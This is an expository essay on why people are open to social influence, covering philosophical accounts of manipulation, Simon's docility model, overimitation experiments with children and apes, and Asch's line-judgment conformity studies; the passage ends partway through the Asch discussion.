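# Why people are easy to influence, and when being influenced is a sign that something is wrong

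## What it means for influence to be a sign that something is wrong

Social influence is any change in what a person believes, wants or does that is caused by what someone else says or does. Solomon Asch, the psychologist who ran the best-known experiments on conformity, opened his Scientific American article *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) by calling it a truism that such influence shapes everyone's practices, judgments and beliefs. His first example was a child picking up a dialect. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have since asked why people are so open to influence, and when that openness is a weakness.

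Suppose a new employee spends her first week naming files by her own scheme and eating at her desk. By the second month, without being ordered to, she uses the office's file names, eats at half past twelve with everyone else and copies her manager into every message to a client. She may be sensibly following colleagues who have had years to find out which file names cause trouble. She may just want them to like her. Or she may go along with anything, and would backdate an invoice if a colleague asked her to. Her behaviour in the second month looks the same in each case.

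To conclude that something is wrong with a person because she was influenced, an observer needs an idea of what the fault could be and some estimate of how much more often people with that fault behave this way than people without it. A fault here means something that has gone wrong in a person, group or machine that makes decisions. One wrong answer is not enough to show a fault, because sound decision-makers give wrong answers too.

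### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is influence that is wrongful or exploitative, but people can agree on that definition and still disagree about which influences are wrongful. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) surveys attempts at a more informative definition. In its main example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and will not use force. He can still exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her doubt her own judgment, make her feel guilty, nag her, or let her see that he will sulk if she refuses. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

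Many philosophers start from the idea that manipulation is trickery, or the related idea that it gets around the target's reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Noggle's 1996 account is broader. It holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make them fall short of these standards, as Iago does with Othello. But trickery does not explain open pressure, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone or friends pressing someone to smoke. Stretching "getting around reason" to cover every influence other than argument is too broad, because graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for an interview would then count as manipulation.

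Nagging and sulking fit better with the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a typical case in 1986. A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug, and the patient, intimidated but unconvinced, takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept that other manipulation works by trickery, but defining manipulation as pressure or trickery doesn't explain why one word covers both.

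Michael Klenk defines manipulation by facts about the influencer. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he describes it as influence that aims at a goal by means that are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. The manipulator uses whatever works and is indifferent to whether the target gets good reasons. In a case Klenk borrows, a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election, and on his view she is manipulating them. Manipulation requires no intention on this view, so a recommender system that picks the next video to keep people watching qualifies because of its function. Klenk's earlier *(Online) Manipulation* called such influence careless, but he later found the word misleading because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. He concedes that he still needs to give a fuller account of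 what it takes to reveal reasons, and that the definition may be too broad. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case, and Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, similarly doubts that manipulation can be separated from good counsel.

Which account is right affects how we should judge the person who gave in. If Irving tricks Tonya, she ends up with a false belief or a misplaced emotion, so she is making a mistake, though he caused it. If he threatens to sulk, she may have made no mistake, since his sulking would be unpleasant for her and she may be right to avoid it. Noggle's more recent theory does count yielding to pressure as a mistake, because it treats yielding as weakness of will, though he grants that this may not convince everyone. On Klenk's account, the manipulation lies in how Irving chose his means,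 so an observer can't infer anything about Tonya from it.

Who benefits from the influence doesn't settle whether something is wrong either. In an example from Noggle, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is wavering, and Irving manipulates her into going through with it. Tonya benefits, but it still seems that Irving would have done better to find an honest way to help her.

### Signals, cues and coercion

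Biologists face a similar problem with animals, whose reasons and intentions are much harder to establish, so they look at what evolved. Thomas Scott-Phillips (2008), adapting a definition by John Maynard Smith and David Harper, defines a signal as an act or bodily structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because it does so, and works because the others' response also evolved. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) discusses signals alongside cues and coercion.

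| | Did the sender's behaviour evolve to affect the receiver? | Did the receiver's response evolve to be affected by it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes | A dog bares its teeth and its rival backs off |
| Cue | No | Yes | An animal reacts to the height of a predator |
| Coercion | Yes | No | A male bird adds red to his plumage, and attracts females whose taste for red evolved for finding seeds |

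Coercion is a technical term here and need not involve a threat. The female bird's attraction to red helps her forage. The male uses that attraction for a purpose it did not evolve to serve, and she may not benefit from responding to him.

Signals last only while both sides benefit. Smit explains why with an imaginary population in which every animal retreats from a threat display, because the display has always meant an attack. An animal that displays whether or not it plans to attack will win every contest, and its kind will spread. Retreating then no longer benefits the other animals, and selection favours those that respond differently. A coercive act can still become a signal if responding to it comes to benefit the receiver. Scott-Phillips argues in *The evolution of communication* that all signals must begin as cues or coercion, since a behaviour and the matching response are unlikely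 to appear at the same moment. According to Smit, cues have been the more common starting point, which makes sense if receivers mostly attend to things that benefit them.

The distinction applies only loosely to people, who did not evolve a specific response to an office's file names. They may have evolved a general readiness to take on what others do and advise, which the economist Herbert Simon called docility. The test is then whether that readiness benefits them across all the occasions on which they use it, so one harmful occasion doesn't count for much. The biologists' definition also leaves out information, and Carazo and Font argue for restoring it in *Putting information back into biological communication*. They have a point about human cases, because whether the new employee was right to follow her colleagues depends a good deal on whether those colleagues knew anything.

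### Four kinds of fault

Suppose she does backdate the invoice because a colleague told her to. Her disposition to take advice may be broken, so that she believes whoever spoke last, regardless of what she already knew. Or the disposition may work as it evolved to, but in surroundings it no longer suits, which is called a mismatch. For example, deferring to the most senior person present works well in a small group where seniority comes from having done the work, but poorly when the senior person has never handled an invoice. Or her disposition may be sound and normally serve her well in this office, but the colleague is exploiting it to hide a theft. A group can also fail even though every member's disposition is sound. Each newcomer reasonably learns the procedure from the one before, and in ten years nobody has checked whether it is legal. Asch worried about such groups. In a passage quoted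 in a Macmillan psychology textbook, he wrote that consensus is productive only when each person contributes independently, from their own experience and insight.

In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) use watches to explain the difference between a broken disposition and a merely limited one. A watch malfunctions when it fails to work as its designer intended, in the conditions its designer intended. A $20,000 watch that loses ten seconds a day, contrary to its advertisement, is therefore malfunctioning, while a cheap watch that loses a minute a day, within its warranted limits, is not. An expensive watch that stops after an hour in a hot oven has not malfunctioned either, because it was not designed to work there.

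Evolution has no intentions, so McKay and Dennett follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan in using an organ's history to determine its function. An immune system that attacks a transplanted heart is working normally in this sense, since transplants played no part in its evolution. They make the same point about eyesight. A short-sighted person sees a distorted world because something in the eye has degenerated. A person who sees a straight stick bend where it enters the water also sees something false, but has nothing wrong with their eyes.

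How common something is does not show whether it is a dysfunction. McKay and Dennett cite rates of short-sightedness of 70 to 90% in some Asian populations, where it is still a dysfunction. Very few sperm cells ever fertilize an egg, but that does not make the rest defective. If nine people in ten give in to some pressure, that alone shows neither that giving in is sound nor that those people are faulty.

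McKay and Dennett consider it forgivable to be fooled by a liar. Even someone who revised every belief by Bayes' theorem, the mathematical rule for adjusting a probability in light of new evidence, would fall for a well-made lie, because good reasoning from false information leads to false conclusions. But lying works only while most people tell the truth, just as harmless species that look like poisonous ones escape predators only while the mimics are rare.

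Extreme gullibility might be a real dysfunction in which a person gives new information too much weight. The opposite bias, giving too much weight to what one already believes, may explain why some paralysed patients have the delusion that they are not paralysed. Looking for dysfunction only in people who are easily influenced will therefore miss some cases. A colleague whom nobody can persuade of anything may be in a worse state than a new employee who goes along with others.

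The line between a breakdown and a forgivable limit is blurred in places, as McKay and Dennett admit. They doubt that any distinction will settle disputes such as how tired someone has to be before a lapse of judgment is forgivable, or whether a false belief formed while drunk is like the watch in the oven. By their test, a mismatch between disposition and surroundings is a forgivable limit, like the immune system's attack on the donor heart, but it can do as much damage as a breakdown. Calling it a fault makes sense if the fault is in the fit between the two, which people can improve by changing either one.

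### How much one observation can show

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if there is a fault, divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio of 1 means the observation is useless as evidence. The figures below are invented.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 learners are faulty. Sound learners change their minds in 60% of exchanges with other people, and faulty ones in 66%, or 1.1 times as often. After one exchange each, 540 sound learners and 66 faulty ones have changed their minds. A learner picked at random from these 606 has about an 11% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% for one picked from all 1,000.

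Suppose the observer now watches for a move towards a false claim, which 10% of sound learners and 60% of faulty ones make, a ratio of 6. Of 1,000 learners, 100 of them faulty, 90 sound and 60 faulty ones make the move, so each of these 150 has a 40% chance of being faulty. Bayes' theorem gives the same result by multiplying the initial odds of a fault, 1 to 9, by the ratio to get 6 to 9. If the exchanges are independent, about nineteen ordinary changes of mind are as strong evidence of a fault as one move towards a false claim.

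A learner with a 40% chance of being faulty is still more likely to be sound. That chance also depends heavily on how common faults are. If only one learner in a hundred is faulty, the same move towards a false claim raises the chance of a fault from 1% to about 6%.

A skilful liar also lowers the ratio. If a lie convinces half of the sound learners and 60% of the faulty ones, the ratio drops to 1.2. The probability of a fault then rises only from 10% to 12%, which fits McKay and Dennett's leniency towards the victims of liars. The observer also has to know that the claim is false, because an observer who shares the error will mistake every correction for a lapse.

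A group can fail even when each of its members is sound. Applying this arithmetic to individuals won't reveal the failure, because each member behaves as a sound person would and so has a ratio close to 1. To detect it, an observer has to look at the group's decisions and at what its members knew but did not use.

### Informational and normative influence

People also give in for different reasons, and the reason affects what an observer can conclude. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, complained that earlier researchers had used "group influence" for several different things, and separated two of them. Informational influence is influence to accept information from another person as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, people conform to another's expectations because meeting them brings good feeling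 and failing to meet them brings alienation.

*Influencing and Conforming*, a BCcampus textbook chapter, gives examples of informational and normative influence. A traveller who follows the crowd to find the baggage carousel is using the crowd as information. Someone who takes up smoking or buys shoes they can't afford to fit in with friends is responding to a norm. Informational influence normally changes what a person privately believes, while normative influence may change only what they say and do.

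Deutsch and Gerard thought that the two commonly occur together, and the new employee's file names probably show both. But either can occur without the other. A person may say things they disbelieve because others believe them, or may accept an opponent's view as evidence without wanting to agree with the opponent. Deutsch and Gerard also expected informational influence to weaken when a person doubts that the others are right. If everyone in the room finds a question hard, their answers are a poorer guide, although three uncertain judges who agree may still be better evidence than one.

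An observer who sees only the outward act can easily misread it. If the new employee backdates the invoice while privately thinking it wrong, there may be nothing wrong with how she forms beliefs, and any fault lies in what she will do for approval or in an office that makes it hard to refuse. One way to find out whether she privately disagrees is to watch what she does when nobody else will know.

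Five questions apply to any case of influence. How many people gave in, and out of how many? What explains it? Were the people or the source they followed informative? Who gained? Does giving in show a fault, and if so, what kind? Answering the last question requires comparing how people with and without the fault behave in the same situation, not just counting how many gave in. Deutsch and Gerard studied 101 students from psychology courses at New York University, but nobody had first sorted them into those with and without a fault, so the study doesn't allow this comparison.

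## Simon's model of docility, and children who copy useless steps

Docility, the readiness to take on what others do and advise, can benefit a person even when some of the advice is harmful. Herbert Simon (1990) worked out in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* how much harm the advice can do before docility stops being a net benefit. He wanted to explain altruism, which he defined narrowly as behaviour that leaves the altruist with fewer offspring and other people, on average, with more. Giving away money counts only if the giver has fewer children as a result. Biologists could already explain altruism towards close relatives and favours done in the hope of a return, but many of their models allowed for little other altruism.

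### Why docility spreads

Simon starts with a population of n people. A share p of them are altruists and the rest are selfish. Without any altruism, everyone would have X offspring. Each altruist has c fewer, but adds b offspring to the population, distributed among everyone at random. The np altruists therefore add npb offspring among n people, or an average of bp each. On average, an altruist has X − c + bp offspring and a selfish person has X + bp. Selfish people have c more offspring whatever the other numbers are, so if children take after their parents, the altruists die out.

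Simon then adds docility. Docile people pick up skills from others, and also what he calls proper behaviours, the goals and manners that win other people's support. Together these bring them d extra offspring. But the people who teach them also teach altruism as part of proper behaviour, and docile people learn that too. The two types now have:

- docile people: X + d − c + b(c)p
- everyone else: X + b(c)p

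Here p is the share of docile people, and c is how many fewer offspring each of them has because of the altruism they have learned. The benefit to others is now b(c) because it depends on how much sacrifice the society demands. Everyone receives b(c)p, so subtracting one line from the other leaves d − c. Docility spreads whenever d exceeds c.

Suppose docility gives people 0.5 extra offspring. If altruism reduces their offspring by 0.2, docile people have 0.3 more than others, and their share of the population grows. If it reduces their offspring by 0.6, they have 0.1 fewer than others, and their share shrinks. The table's other values are also invented. X is 2, half the population is docile, and the larger sacrifice helps others more.

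| | c = 0.2, b = 1 | c = 0.6, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring of a docile person | 2 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.8 | 2 + 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.75 = 2.65 |
| Offspring of anyone else | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 |
| Population average | 2.65 | 2.7 |
| Docile share in the next generation | 52.8% | 49.1% |

In this example, the heavier demand raises the average for one generation but drives out the people whose sacrifices make that possible. Simon assumes that each further sacrifice does less good than the one before. To maximise the average now, a society should raise its demands until one more offspring lost to an altruist adds only one to the population (db/dc = 1). To make docile people multiply as fast as possible, it should stop earlier, where p(db/dc) = 1, because docile people as a group get back only a share p of what they give. The society should therefore ask almost nothing of them while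 they are rare, and can ask for more as they become common.

### Why the docile pay the tax

Simon calls the offspring people lose through altruism a "tax" on the benefits of docility. Why don't docile people keep the benefits and refuse the tax? Anyone who did would have X + d + b(c)p offspring, more than anyone else, and their type would take over the population.

Simon answers that people can't tell which lessons are for their own good. Most of us avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one. Many people believe that less cholesterol would be good for them, though they haven't reviewed the medical evidence and couldn't judge it if they did. Someone who accepts all this on trust will also accept that she ought to vote, which is a small sacrifice for her and almost never changes the result. Even when she recognises that something is a sacrifice, guilt and shame may push her to make it.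 Simon grants that people would gain by faking proper behaviour if nobody could catch them, but he thinks their ability to deceive others is severely limited.

Simon also argues that screening every piece of advice would destroy much of the value of docility, because people learn from others to avoid working everything out for themselves. His model has no term for the effort of checking, but it is easy to add one, k. A docile person who checks everything and refuses every sacrifice is then ahead of the undocile by d − k, while one who checks nothing is ahead by d − c. Checking is therefore better only if k is less than c. Simon gives no estimate of k, so his conclusion depends on the plausible but unmeasured claim that k is large.

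The benefit d also needs defending, because it is positive only if what people learn from their society is, on balance, better than what they would have worked out alone. Knudsen (2002), in *Simon's Selection Theory*, identifies the assumption that social organisations know better than individuals as critical. He suggests a way to justify it within Simon's model, and proposes a controlled experiment to test Simon's explanation of altruism against the one based on kinship. Secchi (2005), in *Altruism and Selfish Behavior. The Docility Model Revisited*, objects that if d stays above c, selfish people eventually vanish, which has not happened. In his revised model they persist.

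Another difficulty is that b, the good done to others, cancels out of the comparison. Docility would spread just as fast if the sacrifices helped nobody, or helped only the person who demanded them. Simon relies on competition between societies to remove useless demands, since a society that teaches helpful sacrifices will outgrow one that teaches pointless ones. That may work over many generations, but it doesn't protect a docile person from swindlers in the meantime. The number of people who demand the sacrifice also makes no difference in Simon's model, whereas conformist transmission, a rival mechanism, depends on how common a behaviour is.

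### How much exploitation a follower can bear

Salespeople have long taken advantage of this. According to *The world's (truly) oldest profession* (2012), an evolutionary account of marketing, saying yes to people we like or who have done us a favour probably helped our ancestors maintain useful relationships. But strangers can use the same tendency to cheat us outside the settings in which it evolved. A gift as small as a can of Coca-Cola makes people more likely to agree to a later request.

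Simon's inequality can be adapted to such cases. Suppose a person who follows a piece of advice gains B if its source is honest and loses C if the source is exploiting them. If a share e of all advice is exploitative, the average gain from following a piece of advice is (1 − e)B − eC, which is positive as long as e is below B/(B + C). When the loss is four times the gain, following advice is beneficial on average only if less than one-fifth of it is exploitative.

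Suppose one in ten pieces of advice is exploitative. Someone who follows ten pieces gains 9B and loses 4B, which leaves her 5B better off than someone who never takes advice. The limit drops as the possible loss grows relative to the gain. If the loss is 99 times the gain, following advice is worthwhile only when fewer than one piece in a hundred is exploitative. That is why it can make sense to take a stranger's tip about a restaurant but not about one's life savings, even if strangers are equally honest about both.

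This compares following everything with following nothing, but people can also check before they follow. If a check always exposes an exploiter and reduces the follower's gain by k, the average gain is (1 − e)B − k, which beats blind following when k is less than eC. With one exploiter in ten and a loss of 4B, a check is worth making if k is less than 0.4B. Simon is right that checking everything is usually a waste, but a sensible follower would still check when a mistake would do a lot of harm or a check takes little effort. Biologists who study copying in animals and people have reached a similar conclusion. Kendal (2020) reports that copying others indiscriminately is rarely beneficial, and that theory predicts individuals will be choosy about what they copy, when, and from whom.

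### A useless step in plain view

If people accept things unchecked only because checking takes effort, they should check when a glance is enough. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, ran an experiment that bears on this prediction, although they designed it to find out when apes copy actions and when they only pursue results.

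The experiment used two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box, poked a stick into the hole underneath, and then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. In the top hole, the stick only hit a barrier, which was visible in the clear box but hidden in the opaque one. Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen Scottish nursery-school children aged three and four each tried both boxes. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

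| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Six chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Six chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Eight children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Eight children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless poke when they couldn't see what it did and mostly dropped it when they could. Those that started with the clear box seem to have remembered what they had learned. In separate tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach the food over one that couldn't, and they understood that a transparent panel would block it. The children kept poking even when they could see what the poke did. In a pilot study, some had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main study she told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and left the room. This change made no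 obvious difference. The groups were small, but the contrast between the species is large.

Psychologists now call this overimitation. In *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), Lyons and two colleagues tried to train three- to five-year-olds out of it. The experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, usually adding a pointless step, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He praised the children when they spotted the silly step and corrected them when they missed it. Then he brought out unfamiliar, largely transparent objects, each with a toy turtle inside, and again added a pointless step.

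The 63 children who watched him copied a great deal. For the three objects, their odds of working the useless mechanism were 147, 22 and 5 times those of children who had not watched. The children who had been best at spotting silly steps in training copied as much as the rest.

To test whether the children were only being polite, the experimenter told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize. Then, pretending to be in a hurry, he asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. On two of the three objects, the children worked the useless mechanism about as often as before. On the third they did so less often, but still four times as often as children who had never seen him do it. Another 29 children were explicitly warned that he might do something "silly and extra" and that they should not copy him. Their copying did not fall significantly, though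 with so few children the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Lyons concludes that when children see an adult handle an unfamiliar object on purpose, they automatically take everything the adult does as information about how the object works, and so come to believe that the useless step is necessary. This would be informational influence, and it comes close to Simon's acceptance without evaluation. But the copying has limits. Children often found an easier way to perform the useless step. Even young children also know that one thing can't normally move another without touching it, and when the adult performed the step on one half of an object and took the turtle from another half that wasn't connected to it, children performed the step about as rarely as those who had seen no demonstration.

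### Mistaken belief or social rule

Another explanation is that children copy the useless step because they think it is part of the proper way of doing things. On this view, as Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe it, the child thinks that everyone ought to perform the step and that leaving it out is a mistake, like an illegal move in a game. Such a child may know that the step does nothing.

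*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* supports this view. The children watched actions on familiar objects, so they were unlikely to be confused about how the objects worked. Even so, 62% copied an unnecessary action at least once, and older children copied more. Afterwards, children who had copied an action rated it as sillier than children who had not, which is hard to explain if they copied it because they mistakenly thought it was necessary.

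Some evidence from apes also counts against a purely causal explanation. In *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, Clay and Tennie (2018) pointed out that Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks, so they may have copied where the stick went rather than the action itself. Clay and Tennie therefore had an adult make two gestures over a small wooden box, then open it to reveal a reward. In one condition, she rubbed the lid with the back of her hand, then rotated her wrist in the air beside the box. In the other, she traced a cross on the lid, then ran a finger round the groove. After three demonstrations, the participant received an identical-looking box that would not open.

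At a science museum in Birmingham, 42 of the 53 children who saw gestures copied at least one, and they did so before trying to prise the box open. None of the 19 children in a control group, who saw no gestures, made any. At a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 46 bonobos saw the same demonstrations and none copied a gesture. They bit, pounded, kicked and shook the box, and ten of them handed it back to the experimenter, apparently asking for help.

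Of the 27 children who saw the wrist movement, 18 copied it, although the hand never touched the box. If children don't believe that one thing can affect another without touching it, as Lyons found, most of these 18 probably didn't think the gesture was part of how the box worked. They may have been joining in, or doing what they thought the adult expected. The adult stayed in the room while they tried the box, which Clay and Tennie acknowledge probably encouraged copying.

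People also copy useless steps without an audience. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As visitors approached, an accomplice posing as another visitor opened it with a mixture of useful and useless steps. Most of the children and most of the adults who then tried it copied every useless step. None of them knew they were in an experiment, and nobody had asked them to copy. They were therefore unlikely to be copying to please an experimenter, but they may have mistakenly believed the steps were necessary or followed a rule about how one ought to use an exhibit.

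Both explanations are probably right in different situations. An unfamiliar device gives a child a reason to treat an adult's actions as information about how it works, while a gesture in the air looks more like a custom. The difference matters for judging the child, because a child who believes a useless step is necessary is mistaken, while one who performs it as a custom may not be.

Children also copy more selectively than these results suggest. Evans (2018) notes that other researchers have called human imitation "mindless", but the study found that children were often selective. According to Science News' *Kids are selective imitators, not extreme copycats*, nearly all the children who watched four adults open a useless door before taking out a sticker copied them every time. When one of the four got the sticker without opening the useless door, only about 40% of the children opened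 it on their first try, and that share fell by nearly half on later tries. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied kind and unkind models equally, but came to prefer the kind ones when they learned that there was more than one solution. Children may need to see an alternative before they show the choosiness that Kendal describes.

### Children who copy less

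Most of these children lived in rich Western countries. Earlier studies had found that San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia overimitated about as much as children in Brisbane, and some researchers had called overimitation a universal human trait. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, doubted that it was universal, because Western societies had already transformed the lives of these San and Aboriginal groups. They went to the Central African Republic to study the Aka, who live by hunting and gathering in the rainforest, and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu.

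In each group, a local man showed participants how to get a piece of bubble gum out of a clear box. The first four of his six steps were useless. Among those who got the gum, Berl and Hewlett counted how many had copied none of the useless steps. Among Aka children aged four to seven, 60% had copied none, compared with 15% of Ngandu children and 11% of Aka adults. In British studies with similar boxes, the figure for children of about the same age was zero. Only 15 Aka children and 13 Ngandu children got the gum, so the percentages are rough, and the true figure for Aka children could plausibly be anywhere between 32% and 84%.

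Berl and Hewlett suggest that the Aka's respect for equality and personal autonomy gives children less reason to defer to an adult. They had first trained a Ngandu man to give the Aka the demonstration, but many Aka children, especially girls, declined to take part out of deference to him. Aka children may also grow up with objects whose workings are easier to see, which would make copying every step less useful to them. Aka adults copied freely, so the Aka do have the tendency, but it seems to appear later.

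Such results are hard to compare across studies. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that researchers often record only whether a child performed an action, not how many times or in what order. A child who taps a box once can get the same score as one who reproduces the whole routine. Experimenters also chat with some children beforehand and seldom report it, and a tempting prize may affect how children see the task. Most studies reward the child with something visible, but many customs children learn, such as preparing offerings for the dead, have no visible result.

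Recent experiments have varied who gives the demonstration, using parents, teachers, puppets and robots. Some found more copying of familiar people, and others found more copying of strangers or machines. In a 2025 experiment by Hu and Li, cited by Marin and colleagues, a robot's efficient demonstration did not reduce overimitation in five- and six-year-olds. In Evans's study, a single efficient adult reduced it sharply. Children may give less weight to a better method when a robot shows it, though the two designs may also differ in other ways.

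### Whether people learn whom to copy

Simon treats docility as partly inherited, so natural selection can act on it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn some of their rules for when and whom to copy. In *Blackboxing* (2016), she criticizes biologists and economists for cataloguing these rules, which they call social learning strategies, and estimating their benefits without asking what mental processes carry them out. She thinks this neglect contributed to a premature conclusion that learning from others is generally better than learning alone.

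In her account, most of the strategies come from general-purpose learning processes that other animals also have. She compares them to the motion of planets, which stay in their orbits without using a rule. Other strategies, found only in humans, are explicit rules that people learn from their culture, and she compares these to a cook's recipes. One example is the rule to copy people who grew up with digital technology when one needs help with a computer.

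If Heyes is right, a gullible person's ability to learn may be normal. Someone brought up to trust any man in a good suit has learned a bad rule in the normal way and could learn a better one. We could still use Simon's inequality to judge whether following others brings a net benefit, but genetic selection would no longer explain why people follow the particular sources they do.

The differences between Aka and Ngandu children seem to support Heyes, but they aren't conclusive. Sperber, a cognitive scientist, replies that she says very little about how the environment shapes instincts. Growing up in a community can strengthen or restrain a disposition that people didn't learn there. An inherited readiness to copy could therefore develop earlier in a Ngandu village than in an Aka camp.

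### Whether copying a useless step is a fault

Copying a useless step usually takes very little time. In Berl and Hewlett's data, each useless step copied was associated with about four extra seconds at the box. Suppose that copying a puzzling step saves a minute when the step turns out to be necessary. By the formula for exploitation, with B at 60 seconds and C at 4, copying saves time on average unless more than about 94% of puzzling steps are useless. That makes copying a good policy for a child surrounded by switches, locks and remote controls.

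That doesn't fully excuse copying with a clear box, where the child could see that the step is useless and save the four seconds. If Lyons is right about the cause, this is a mismatch, because the child is applying a habit that works on ordinary household devices to an object that an experimenter built to make it fail. But if the child takes the step to be a custom, even "mismatch" is too strong, because copying is partly for learning customs.

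In either case, copying is almost no evidence of whether a particular child has a fault. In Clay and Tennie's study, 79% of the children who saw the gestures copied at least one, and all of them were developing typically. If those children count as sound, the likelihood ratio for copying is at most 1 divided by 0.79, or about 1.3, even if every faulty child copies. Failing to copy could be stronger evidence. Only 21% of the children copied nothing, so the ratio for not copying could be as high as 4.8, though nobody has measured how often faulty children copy nothing. Among the Aka children who got the gum, 60% copied nothing, so the ratio there is at most about 1.7. An observer who relied on the Birmingham figures could badly misjudge an Aka child who went straight for the gum.

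## Asch's line experiments and giving in to a group

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked college students to match lines by length, which they hardly ever got wrong alone, and arranged for everyone else in the room to give the same wrong answer. Students went along with the group even when its answer contradicted what they could plainly see, whereas a child who copies a useless step may believe the step is necessary.

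### Eighteen pairs of cards

Asch (1956) describes the procedure in detail in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. A student arrived for what he thought was an experiment on eyesight and found about eight other students waiting. They were all confederates, secretly working with the experimenter. They left him the next-to-last seat so that he would hear all but one of their answers before giving his own.

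The experimenter put two white cards on the ledge of the blackboard. One had a single black line, and the other had three numbered lines, one of them the same length as the first. The students took turns calling out the number of the line they thought matched. For two rounds everyone agreed. In the third, the line to match was 3 inches long, and the confederates all chose one of 3¾ inches. In the fourth, they matched a 5-inch line with a 4-inch one. They answered the fifth correctly and the next four wrongly, with errors of up to 1¾ inches. Then the experimenter went through the same nine pairs again without a pause, making 18 trials in all. The confederates gave a wrong answer in 12 of them, which were called the "critical" trials. They spoke firmly but didn't argue with the student, look at him or act surprised.

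Asch tested 123 white male students aged 17 to 25 this way at three colleges. Another 37 students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, and got 0.7% of the critical comparisons wrong. The students tested in groups got 36.8% wrong.

| Wrong answers on the 12 critical trials | Students facing the group (123) | Students judging alone (37) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 35 |
| 1 to 3 | 35 | 2 |
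| 4 to 7 | 24 | 0 |
| 8 to 11 | 29 | 0 |
| All 12 | 6 | 0 |

About three-quarters of the students (76%) gave in at least once. But 63% of all answers on critical trials were correct, and the most common number of errors was zero. Someone who hears only the first figure will get the opposite impression of the experiment from someone who hears only the second.

Some students compromised. When the confederates chose the line furthest from the correct length, about a fifth of the students' errors, 50 in all, were choices of the other wrong line. In 49 of those cases, its length was between those of the correct line and the group's choice. Asch took this to mean that the students felt pulled both by what they saw and by what they heard.

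### One dissenter, and answers the group could not see

Asch then varied the size of the group. In his Scientific American article, he reported that a single opponent hardly affected the students. With two opponents, students made errors on 13.6% of critical trials, and with three, on 31.8%. Adding more, up to 15, made little further difference.

Breaking the group's unanimity mattered much more. With one partner who answered correctly, students made a quarter as many errors. They felt warmly towards him but denied that he was why they had resisted the majority. When the partner answered correctly at first and then joined the majority, students became about as likely to give in as if they had never had a partner. When he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

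The partner might have helped by confirming what the student saw, so Asch tried a dissenter who was even more wrong than the majority. Errors dropped to 9%. This dissenter didn't support the correct answer, but he made it less strange to disagree. He also showed that people in the room could see the lines differently, which made the majority's agreement weaker evidence.

If students gave in only to avoid standing out, hiding their answers from the group should have stopped them from conforming. The evidence is mixed. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's line task. In 14 of them, the other group members did not learn the participant's answers. Bond and Smith expected less conformity in these 14, but the difference was not significant. This comparison is weak because the 14 experiments differed from the rest in other ways and the experimenter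 still saw the answers. Deutsch and Gerard compared the two arrangements directly and found more conformity face to face than when participants sat in separate booths. Privacy probably helps somewhat, but a person alone in a booth still knows what the others said and may wonder whether the others are right.

### What the students said afterwards

Asch interviewed every student straight after the session. Of 54 students asked whether the others had made them doubt their accuracy, 70% said yes. Of 47 asked whether they had doubted their eyesight, 40% said yes. Even those who never gave in were often worried, but Asch thought they differed from the rest in being able to recover from doubt.

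Asch found that students yielded in three ways. A very few seemed not to know they had given in, and insisted that they had always named the line that looked right. Others decided that they must be wrong because so many people disagreed with them. One of these, who gave in eight times, described himself as "visually sure I was right" but certain, on reflection, that he was wrong. The last group knew their answer was false but gave it anyway because they could not bear to look different.

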